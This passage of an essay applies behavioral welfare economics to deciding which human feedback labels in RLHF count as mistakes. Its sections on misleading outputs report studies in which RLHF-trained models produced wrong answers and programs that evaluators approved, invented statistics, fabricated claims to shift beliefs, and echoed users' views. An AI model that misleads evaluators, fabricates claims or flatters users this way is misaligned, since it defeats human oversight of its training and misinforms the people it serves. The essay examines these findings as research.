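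These labels would pass every filter. People who tried the program were clearly paying attention, and they would report no doubts. If 80 percent of labelers pick A, a unanimity rule with panels of three would widen the Bradley–Terry gap from 1.39 to 4.16. A reward model trained on many such pairs would flag the labels for B, as in the example of labelers who skim and pick the longer response. Yet these labelers are wrong about what A does, the kind of error that best fits Bernheim's definition of a mistake.

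### Feedback that follows a false belief

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether people give different feedback when they hold different beliefs about a task. They asked 211 people, mostly undergraduates, to help an elf plan a route to a cookie across a grid with holes. Everyone had the same goal. The map showed either dry grass or ice, and a short text then randomly told each person either that the ground was stable and the edges safe, or that it was slippery and sloped toward the holes.

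Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge. They then gave feedback by picking the better of two routes, dragging points on a planned route, and placing obstacles that forced the elf to replan. They never saw the elf move, so they could not correct their beliefs by watching it. The researchers excluded anyone who failed the comprehension questions three times.

The text changed the feedback by about one standard deviation. People who read that the ground was safe favored direct routes along the edge, and people who read that it was slippery favored detours. The estimated total effect was 1.07 standard deviations on the grass maps and 0.99 on the ice maps. Shaheen and colleagues attribute 0.59 of the first total and 0.33 of the second to the change in how dangerous people rated the edge. The rest may reflect beliefs that a single rating missed, or people doing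 what they thought the text wanted them to do. The totals are more certain than the split because the researchers randomized the text, not the belief. The effect did not differ significantly among the three kinds of feedback, so a developer could not avoid the problem by replacing comparisons with corrections.

A reward learner would misread this feedback by treating a fear of falling as a preference. To compute the best routes, the researchers subtracted 1 point for each step and 100 for falling into a hole, and on slippery ground the elf slipped toward the hole one time in three. A person who believes the ground is slippery therefore expects to lose about 33 points on each tile beside a hole and will take four extra steps to avoid one. If the ground is actually stable and the learning algorithm assumes she knows this, it can explain the 4 points she gives up only by inferring that she dislikes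 tiles beside holes by at least 4 points. The trained system would then avoid those tiles even though they are safe.

The grid is simple and the two texts were blunt, so subtler misconceptions may have smaller effects. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) changed a less obvious belief, about how capable the AI system is. One group watched a video of a self-driving car obeying the traffic laws, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each with one faster clip and one more cautious clip.

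To pass the researchers' attention checks, participants had to strongly prefer normal driving to a crash and to running a red light, and say they were extremely confident. Only 146 of 259 people passed, and the analysis used 46 from each group and only their extremely confident answers. Even so, people who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than people who had seen the car drive well. The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would lean further toward caution about two times in three, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

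Their preferences depended on the car's skill because a fast route is better only if the car can drive it. Dandekar and colleagues also simulated labelers with different beliefs about how often a system acts at random. When the system never acted at random, labels from a labeler who knew this led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 from a labeler who thought it did so half the time. When the system did act at random half the time, the correct belief led to a return of −7.36, and the belief that it never did led to −8.45. The correct belief did best at three of the four rates of random action they tried, but at 10 percent, the belief that the system never acted at random did better.

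### Wrong answers that win approval

Labelers can also form a false belief from the response itself. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a language model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write test cases and run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments, up to $9 for a program.

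After training, people approved the model's answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The last two columns show how often a majority of three people would approve these answers if their errors were independent.

| Task and reward used in training | One person, before | One person, after | Majority of three, before | Majority of three, after |
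|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 37% | 72% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 45% | 79% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 21% | 47% |

A majority vote reduces errors as long as fewer than half of the labelers are misled, but once more than half are, adding labelers makes the verdict worse. Agreement between labelers doesn't reveal the problem. The judges' verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the truth.

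Carelessness doesn't explain the results. The students spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training, 558 seconds versus 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them. People in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. They were also harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests. In the question task, people became more likely to say with full confidence that a wrong answer was correct, sometimes because the model had invented a statistic.

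Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary training caused this. They found that the code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable, according to GPT-4o, and that the reward model was never given the passage. Because the model could not learn to answer correctly, it learned to give answers that sounded right. When they supplied full passages and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. The newer model also showed no such reward hacking with the short passages, though it learned little. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the prompts, but they did not rerun that training.

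The criticism weakens the claim that standard training makes systems as misleading as Wen and colleagues reported. It mostly doesn't affect the human results, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. Attentive, well-paid people with the right tools approved almost half of the wrong programs, whatever made the outputs misleading. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

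A newer experiment, in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), shows this incentive in a model rewarded only for how far it shifted a receiver's belief. Over 100 training steps against a stubborn receiver, the model went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six. The receivers were apparently simulated, so we can't tell from this experiment how people would respond.

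Labelers may also hold the false belief before they see any responses. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic's feedback data, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. If most labelers share a misconception, an answer that repeats it will probably beat one that corrects it.

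### Asking, showing and asking again

In the median example, a developer can collect evidence for both parts of Bernheim's definition. The developer first asks the labeler what A will return for 1, 2, 3 and 4. A labeler who answers 2.5, the true median, has misunderstood A, which returns 3. This misunderstanding is a characterization failure. The developer then runs both programs on that list, shows the labeler the results, and asks her to choose again. If she switches to B, her first choice was a mistake.

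| | Picks A again | Switches to B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted 2.5 for A (wrong) | She misunderstood A but still wants it. Keep the label. | Her first choice was a mistake. Use the new label. |
| Predicted 3 for A (right) | She knew about the flaw. Keep the label. | She changed her mind, but nothing shows that she misunderstood A. |

A labeler who keeps A may think that the user will only enter lists of odd length, or that a short program is easier to repair. The developer may disagree with her, but she hasn't made a mistake in Bernheim's sense.

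The definition depends on what information the labeler had. Misreading the code for A counts as a failure because the labeler had the code in front of her and could have tried four numbers. The people who read that the elf's ground was safe could not have checked. If the text was false, they reasoned well from bad information, and whoever wrote it is responsible for correcting it. The same applies to labelers who rely on a developer's wrong instructions.

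A developer who shows a labeler a failed test also hints at the answer he wants. To measure how strong the hint is, he could show a random share of labelers a result that doesn't distinguish the programs, such as both being right on a list of odd length, and ask them to choose again. If 10 percent of these labelers switch and 70 percent of those who saw the failure do, most of the switching in the second group comes from the new information.

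### Discard the label or correct the belief?

Suppose 100 labelers judge the median pair and 80 pick A. Of these, 60 wrongly expect A to return 2.5. The other 20, and the 20 who pick B, understand both programs. After seeing the test results, 50 of the 60 switch to B. The gap depends on what the developer does with those 60 labels:

| Treatment of the 60 labels | Labels for A | Labels for B | Gap in favor of A |
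|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 80 | 20 | 1.39 |
| Discard them | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Correct the belief and ask again | 30 | 70 | −0.85 |
| Flip them | 20 | 80 | −1.39 |

Discarding their labels removes the false belief, but it also leaves out what those 60 people would have wanted if they had understood the programs. The remaining labels come from people who noticed the flaw on their own, and who are probably better programmers than the rest and may care about different things. Flipping the labels overrules the ten people who still want A.

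Asking again takes more work, since it requires a test that exposes the error and a second judgment from each labeler. If the developer cares only about correctness, the test alone shows which program is better, and he doesn't need the labeler's choice. Asking again is most useful when correctness has to be weighed against something else, such as readability. He could also ask a sample of labelers again to estimate how many would switch, and apply the result to similar pairs.

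Corrections can also overshoot. After the course on compound interest that Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi evaluated, people raised their valuations indiscriminately. Similarly, a labeler who has just seen a neat program fail might start to distrust every neat program. The elf experiment suggests that a few sentences can change people's beliefs a great deal, so a developer could correct labelers' mistakes with a short explanation, but could also mislead them if he is wrong about the facts.

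Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labelers about a system's known limits before they start, and showing them its latest behavior between rounds of training. They say the success of this approach depends on whether labelers can understand technical information, and they did not test whether it leads to better-trained systems. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching the system is enough, because a cautious person may never let it try the action that would prove her fear wrong, and people often keep their beliefs about risk despite contrary evidence.

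### Tools and advice

The students who judged programs could run the code, but they still missed errors because they chose the tests themselves. Someone who hasn't thought of lists of even length won't test one. Better help would have to come from outside the labeler's own understanding of the problem. Wen and colleagues describe how researchers have used language models to provide such help by generating test cases, writing critiques, breaking a task into smaller parts, and debating each other. They note that most of this work has not examined the subtle, misleading errors that matter here.

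Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, make the general case for helping people judge. Their chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization, starts from two facts that behavioral economics has struggled to reconcile: people make mistakes, and people want different things. They write the error in a person's decision as

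$$\varepsilon(X) = D(X) - D^*(X),$$

where $X$ stands for her tastes and circumstances, $D$ is what she chooses, and $D^*$ is what she would choose after carefully processing all the information she could feasibly have had at the time. They call this target reflective equilibrium, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. An economist who defers to every choice assumes that the error is about zero. One who nudges everybody toward saving more assumes that the error has the same sign for everyone.

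Agreement filters rely on a similar assumption, that errors scatter around the right answer, so the majority is close to it. When most labelers share a false belief, their errors shift the majority answer in the same direction.

Ludwig and colleagues propose algorithms that act as "thought partners", which could explain what the options are, make forecasts that people tend to get wrong, and point out common traps in reasoning. Part of their evidence comes from help that didn't involve AI. In New York City, 47 percent of people who received a court summons for a minor offense failed to appear, and a clearer form cut that by 7 percentage points. Many of those who missed court had presumably misunderstood the form, though courts treated their absence as a choice. In a savings program, 286 of 315 employees accepted an offer of advice from a financial consultant. Those who met him didn't all make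 the same decision, as 28 percent raised their savings at once, 56 percent committed to doing so at their next pay raise, and 16 percent decided against it.

The evidence for AI helpers is thinner. Ludwig and colleagues had a language model rewrite a confusing credit card offer. They expect that readers would understand the new version better, but they did not test this, and they don't discuss labeling. A helper trained on human approval might also share the labelers' misconceptions or have learned to sound convincing. A tool that runs a program on unusual inputs is safer in this respect, because the labeler can see what the program did without trusting anyone's account of it.

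They also suggest that a developer check whether people have reached considered judgment by offering a small random sample of them other suggestions and framings and seeing whether their choices change. They call this measure imperfect, and one problem is that it can miss false beliefs that labelers share. A labeler who is sure that the median program works will keep choosing it however the developer words the question. Only new information about the program's behavior would change her choice, so a stable choice is good evidence of considered judgment only if the test included the facts she might have missed.

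### Changing the question

A developer can also redesign the labeling task. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to bring people's choices closer to the learning algorithm's assumptions in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (revised April 2026). Subjects compared short routes of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1, and reaching the goal added 50.

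An algorithm can assume that people compare clips by partial return, the points earned within the clip, or by regret, the points lost by not making the best possible moves. Suppose each move loses 1 point, each coin earns 1 point, and both clips last three moves. In the first clip, the vehicle collects two coins but ends three steps farther from the goal than it started. In the second, it moves three steps toward the goal. The partial returns are −1 and −3, so the first clip scores higher. But the first vehicle then needs six more moves than the second to reach the goal. It loses 6 points on those moves after gaining 2 from the coins, so its regret is 4, while the second vehicle's is 0. An algorithm that assumes partial return would therefore treat a person who picks the direct route as mistaken, even though she has understood everything.

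Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three changes. Some labelers saw the partial return or regret of each clip, some were trained to calculate it, and some were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" The display groups had about 40 people each, and the other groups had 9 or 10.

| Change | Assumption | Did choices fit it better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
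|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Display the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train people | Partial return | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Train people | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then use a different grid | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then use a different grid | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
| Reword the question | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
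| Reword the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

The last column is the better test of whether labels became more useful, because it measures how often the learned reward leads to near-optimal behavior under the true scoring rules. The researchers judged it by eye from plotted curves. In two cases, fit and usefulness did not improve together. People trained on partial return matched the algorithm's assumption more closely, but the algorithm learned a worse reward from them, which the researchers attribute to a known weakness of the partial return assumption. People trained on regret who then moved to a different grid did not fit the assumption any better, yet the learned reward improved. In a further experiment with random teleports, a question meant to encourage one way of judging significantly shifted people toward another.

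These changes improved communication between the person and the algorithm. They were not designed to correct mistaken beliefs, and the subjects had few, because everyone learned the scoring rules beforehand and the researchers replaced or removed subjects who showed poor comprehension. The differences between the assumptions also mostly disappear when labelers compare single responses from a chatbot.

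If the labelers were misinformed, the same approach could make matters worse. Suppose a developer replaced "Which program do you prefer?" with "Which program is more likely to be correct?" for the median pair. Labelers who had preferred B for other reasons would switch to A if they thought both programs worked but were more confident in A, the shorter one. The labels would become more uniform and easier to fit, but a larger share would be wrong. A form that ran both programs on a list of four numbers and showed labelers the results before they chose would help more, because it would change what they know. In the lottery experiments, too, people made fewer errors when they filled in the tables before choosing.

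## Where does the comparison between labels and welfare choices fail?

Economists developed their rules for excluding choices for people like Norma, who eats the fruit from the box she picks. A labeler who compares two programs for finding a median will probably never use either, and the choice instead affects the user who asked for the program. The economists' reasons for trusting Norma's choices therefore only partly apply to the labeler.

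### Judging for someone else

Bernheim defers to people's choices because each person's life is her own and nobody else can observe her experience. Neither reason applies to a labeler who compares two answers to a stranger's question, because the answer affects the stranger's life and the labeler can only guess what the stranger needs. A developer who overrules the labeler may be wrong about the answers, but he does not interfere with the labeler's life, as a planner would interfere with Norma's by giving her pears when she wants apples.

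Bernheim also wants the choice and the analysis to serve the same purpose. A policy maker has to select something for Norma, and Norma does the same when she chooses for herself. When she answers a survey, she selects only words. In his example, Norma says at a party that wine would make her happier than soda, but she takes the soda because she has to drive home. Her remark is truthful but leaves out something that matters to her. A label is more like this remark than like her choice of soda, because the labeler receives neither response and only reports which one she would call better.

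Bernheim's doubts about surveys apply to labels too. Respondents may give answers that make them look good, or put little thought into them because thinking takes effort. In pilot surveys that Bernheim ran with Jim Andreoni, one group predicted how happy they would feel after a bad event, and another group predicted how happy they would report being. The second group gave significantly higher numbers. Labelers may similarly call a polite answer better when they would rather receive a blunt one.

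Ratings on a scale may also shift with the rater's idea of what is normal. Most people expect a colostomy to make them extremely unhappy. Patients who have had one report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to reverse it. Bernheim suspects that these patients rate their happiness against a new idea of what is normal. Similarly, a labeler who has just graded fifty poor responses may grade the next one more generously. Comparing two responses side by side mostly avoids this problem because the labeler judges both at the same moment.

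Pay and influence can give labelers reasons to misreport their judgments. If a developer grades labelers against the researchers' picks, a labeler protects her job by guessing what the researchers would choose. A labeler who cares how the system turns out may exaggerate. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Vincent Conitzer, Rachel Freedman and others give the example of someone who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 but expects two others to give it 6. If she gives it 3, the average is 5. If she gives it 0, the average is 4, closer to the 3 she wants. The median would be 6 either way. A rule that drops scores far from the rest would remove her exaggerated 0, but it would also remove a sincere 0. Norma has no such motive when she picks her own lunch, because she gains nothing by exaggerating her dislike of pears.

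### Errors against a guideline

Labels are in one respect easier to check than consumer choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that labelers typically judge how good a response is of its kind, for example how well it follows the user's instructions, rather than report what they would want as users. If the developer has written down what "good" means, a label can be wrong by that standard whatever the labeler prefers.

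Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject most attempts in behavioral welfare economics to identify mistaken choices, but they make an exception for energy tariffs. When several suppliers sell the same energy at different prices, the ranking by price doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so it is reasonable to call paying more a mistake. They contrast this with an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who chose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. No outside ranking shows whether either figure is too high or too low.

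With a precise guideline, a developer can identify some labels as errors without a theory of the labeler's preferences, much as an economist can use prices to identify some mistaken choices of tariff. Suppose the guideline requires answers about a medicine to state the maximum daily dose, and ranks an answer that omits it below one that includes it. Response A is warm but omits the dose, and response B is curt but includes it. A label for A is then an error, whether the labeler overlooked the rule or knew it and thought it foolish. Only overlooking the rule could be a mistake in Bernheim's sense.

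A labeler may also pick B, the answer that meets the guideline, just because it is shorter. Bernheim and colleagues would discard a choice that was right only by luck, but the developer can keep this label because he wants to know which answer meets the guideline, and the label is correct.

Few guidelines are this precise throughout. Many require labelers to pick the more helpful response, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that judging helpfulness means working out what the other person is trying to do and whether the response helps. Two labelers who both know the guideline may disagree about whether a student who asks how to study wants tips or encouragement. If the developer treats his own view as the guideline's meaning and discards the label that conflicts with it, he is again discarding a label because he disagrees with it.

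The guideline can also be flawed. If 40 percent of labelers break the rule about doses and can explain it correctly, their labels count as errors under the guideline, but they are also evidence that the rule may be flawed. Perhaps many of the medicines are skin creams with no maximum daily dose. A developer who deletes these labels without counting them loses that evidence.

A filter also cannot fix a badly chosen question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a system that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most users saying yes. Their answers may accurately reflect what they would enjoy, but they leave out the legal and moral claims of the copyright holders. A developer who wanted a judgment that takes everything into account would have collected sincere answers to a different question.

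### Users who rate answers to their own questions

Some developers also ask a user to compare two answers to a question she has just asked. Bernheim's reasons for deference apply much more fully here, because the user knows what she was trying to do and the answer affects her own life. If a student asks how to study and prefers a friendly reply to a list of tips, a developer who flips her label imposes his taste on her.

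A user's judgment of an answer can rest on a misunderstanding, because people use most answers for some further purpose. A patient who prefers an answer that gives the wrong dose misunderstands what would happen if she followed it, and the developer can check the dose without knowing her tastes. The developer therefore has more reason to defer to users on tone, length and format than on facts.

A developer may want to leave out some users' judgments that are not mistakes. Infante and colleagues describe a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child's wish for chocolate makes sense given every reason the child can understand, so the parent is overruling the wish, not correcting an error. A developer who drops votes for flattering answers because he thinks flattery is bad for people is doing the same thing, and it would be wrong for him to call those votes noise. A developer may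 also ignore the vote of a user who wants help harming someone. She may understand the answer perfectly, and the reason to ignore her vote is to protect the person she would harm.

Her authority is also limited when the developer trains one system on everyone's votes, because her vote then affects the answers other people read, and she has no more authority on those answers than a labeler does. The table compares four kinds of judges.

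| Who judges | Who lives with the result | What can show that the judgment is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer choosing for herself | The consumer | Evidence that she misunderstood her options |
| A user comparing answers to her own question | The user, and others if the system learns from her vote | Evidence that she misunderstood the answers |
| A labeler guessing what users want | Users | Also, what users themselves prefer |
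| A labeler applying a precise guideline | Users | The guideline |

Developers can test the case in the third row, but economists rarely have such a test for a consumer. Suppose labelers mostly pick response A over response B, and the developer then shows both responses to 200 people who asked similar questions. If 150 of them prefer B, the labels for A were poor guesses about most users, even if every labeler read carefully. The labels were still right about the other 50, so the developer has reason to give A less weight but not to conclude that nobody wants it.

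### When a predictive filter decides whose judgment counts

A developer could object that filtering labels overrules no one, because he only drops data that make his predictions worse, as any statistician would. An economist, by contrast, has to justify setting aside what a person chose. Their aims do differ, but whether the objection holds depends on what the developer is predicting.

Someone who wants to forecast choices should usually keep the mistakes that people repeat. A shop that expects customers like Norma to go on misremembering the yellow box should stock it accordingly. Dropping random slips can improve a forecast because they follow no pattern, but dropping an error that many labelers share makes their next choices harder to predict. A developer who removes shared errors must therefore be predicting something else, such as the correct answer or what users would want after reflection,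 and needs to specify that target.

A filter remains a tool for prediction if the developer decides what to predict before choosing the filter, and then tests it on judgments it did not help to select. If dropping hurried labels improves predictions of what a representative group of users prefers, the developer can drop them without claiming that any of them was a mistake.

When the filter also selects the test data, it can raise a model's measured accuracy without improving the model. Suppose 800 of 1,000 test labels come from one country, where 70 percent of labelers prefer blunt replies, and 200 come from another, where 30 percent do. A reward model that always favors the blunt reply matches 620 labels, or 62 percent. Suppose a check written in idiomatic English then removes half of the second country's labels, regardless of which reply they favored. The same model matches 590 of the remaining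 900, or 66 percent, because the filter has reduced the second country's share of the labels from 20 to 11 percent. A developer who reports the 66 percent as progress has made a decision, perhaps without noticing, about whose judgment counts.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, explains that when a system learns values from behavior, someone must still decide whether to include everybody or to exclude people who are manifestly unethical or unreasonable. More data about what people choose can't settle this, because people can be wrong about what they ought to do.

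Developers can have predictive or moral reasons for selecting the same labelers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that if most labelers are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their labels will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest that developers might instead select the people whom the harm would affect most directly. One reason is that these people tend to know more about the effects, which is a claim about prediction that a developer could test. Another is that they have a stronger moral claim to decide, which no accuracy score can test.

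Most voting rules are anonymous, meaning the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer et al. note that a developer might break this rule by giving more weight to experienced evaluators, and they leave open whether the norms of democratic voting apply to AI development. There is little reason to weight labelers equally when they are applying a guideline, since some apply it more accurately than others. But when people speak about a system that will affect them, a developer needs a better reason than accuracy to give some of them less weight.

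### Is there a true preference beneath the errors?

Developers who remove noise from human feedback assume that the noise obscures an underlying signal. Infante and colleagues criticize a similar assumption in economics. They use "preference purification" to mean treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen with perfect reasoning.

Infante and colleagues' main example is a cafeteria that Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler made famous in arguing for "nudges", changes in presentation that steer people toward better choices. A customer named Joe takes cake if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is. To learn what Joe really prefers, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and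 how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. He could then take whichever is at the front, as Joe does, without making any error in reasoning. So removing every flaw in Joe's reasoning might leave his inconsistency in place. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification relies on an imaginary "inner rational agent" inside each person, and that nobody has explained why this agent's preferences would be consistent.

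A labeler who compares two equally kind condolence letters may pick whichever she reads first. If the developer shows each letter first half the time, her picks split evenly, and he doesn't have to decide which were errors. To call any of them errors, he would have to invent a ranking of the two letters.

In *On choice inconsistency*, Oliver (2024) calls it the "error error" to assume that one of two inconsistent choices must be a mistake. He argues that context can change what an option is worth to someone. For instance, a dessert at the front of the counter may seem fresher. He also cites experiments in which people choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. When the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein explained the inconsistency to people who had shown it, most did not want to change their answers.

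Oliver adds that the inconsistency mostly runs in one direction, which he takes as a sign that people intend it. This argument is weaker, because a shared misunderstanding also pushes people in one direction, as it did when subjects mistook the risk-free tasks for lotteries. Oliver would correct obvious errors that most people would agree are misunderstandings, such as a British shop ordering shoes without realizing that the manufacturer uses American sizes. He reports that Sugden opposes letting policymakers identify and correct even these.

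Bernheim agrees that true preferences are a fiction. At a given moment he may be worried about money, pleased by a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall feeling of well-being, so he has to weigh these feelings afresh when he chooses. But he can still identify some mistakes, because his test is whether the person was wrong about the facts. Norma's belief that the yellow box held bananas was false, whether or not she had a fixed ranking of fruit.

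Infante and colleagues see the framework that Bernheim developed with Rangel as close to purification, since it deletes choices made with impaired reasoning. They acknowledge that it leaves some options unranked. This is an important difference from purification, because an economist who accepts such gaps doesn't need a complete set of hidden preferences. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) calls Sugden's critique of appeals to latent preferences powerful but argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives it once economists rethink the moral basis for measuring welfare. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) also answers Sugden's criticisms and describes limitations of Sugden's alternative, which judges policies by the opportunities they give people.

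In *On the Econ within* (2016), the philosopher Daniel Hausman defends purification by questioning three criticisms he finds in Infante and colleagues: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should make choosing easier instead of satisfying such preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden replied in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that he still relies implicitly on an inner rational agent. Part of the difficulty is that the two sides may mean different things by purified preferences. *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022) observes that there is no explicit consensus on what they are supposed to be.

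Ghafouri and colleagues propose removing inconsistent labelers because their answers often reflect no real opinion. If Bernheim is right, consistent labelers also construct their judgments when asked, but weigh things in a similar way each time. The lack of a prior opinion would then be no reason to drop anyone.

### Can labels reveal both preferences and errors?

Suppose there is a true ranking after all. A developer still can't recover it from labels without assuming something about how people err. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observed behavior fits many combinations of preferences and reasoning, including the absurd possibility that people try to get what they like least. The Bradley–Terry model shows how. Add a number $\beta$ for how reliably a labeler follows her preferences:

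$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))\big).$$

If a labeler picks A over B nine times out of ten, her labels fit $\beta = 1$ with A's reward 2.2 higher than B's. They fit $\beta = -1$ with B's reward 2.2 higher equally well, which would mean she usually picks the option she values less. People reject the second explanation for reasons other than the labels, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest model doesn't exclude such explanations either.

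Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also assume that people make sensible use of limited time and thought. A learning algorithm could then give more weight to decisions made after longer deliberation. That assumption is more plausible than treating all errors as random, but people who take longer don't reliably understand better. In the lottery experiments, subjects spent longer on the tables they got wrong.

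Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences should be the goal. They argue that developers should align a system with standards suited to its role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. Labels would then be evidence about a standard, so leaving out unreliable ones would not overrule anybody's welfare. But developers could not tell which labels were unreliable until people agreed on the standard. If labelers disagree about what a good assistant should do, discarding one side's labels settles the negotiation in favor of the other.

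Conitzer and colleagues raise a similar worry about "corrections". They cite a study of kidney allocation in which people became indecisive when their answers had moral consequences. A developer might treat the participants' hesitation as noise, although it may show that they recognized strong claims on both sides. Conitzer and colleagues offer no test for whether a developer lost such information by accident or deliberately removed unwelcome feedback.

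Another of their proposals would make both easier to notice. Labelers would justify each ranking by rating how well the responses satisfy principles from a fixed list, and the system would learn each principle separately, along with how to combine them. A developer could then see whether a labeler misjudged a fact or gave kindness more weight than the developer would. The ratings take more work, and a labeler may choose first and find principles to fit afterward.

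Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (*Full-Stack Alignment*, 2025) extend the criticism to the economists' method. A choice of career over relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure, and economists who exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction need moral ideas from outside the choices to decide which conditions justify exclusion. They propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about and why, which would separate lasting values from addictions and passing fads. They concede that this work is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

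Their objection is strong for addiction, where Bernheim and Rangel have to decide in which states a person's choices should count, but weaker for factual misunderstandings. An economist needs moral premises to conclude that Norma's informed choice deserves respect, but he can find out what is in the yellow box by opening it. A developer can likewise check whether a labeler knew which dose an answer recommended. But whether the labeler's view of good bedside manner should influence the system is a moral question, as Edelman and colleagues rightly say.
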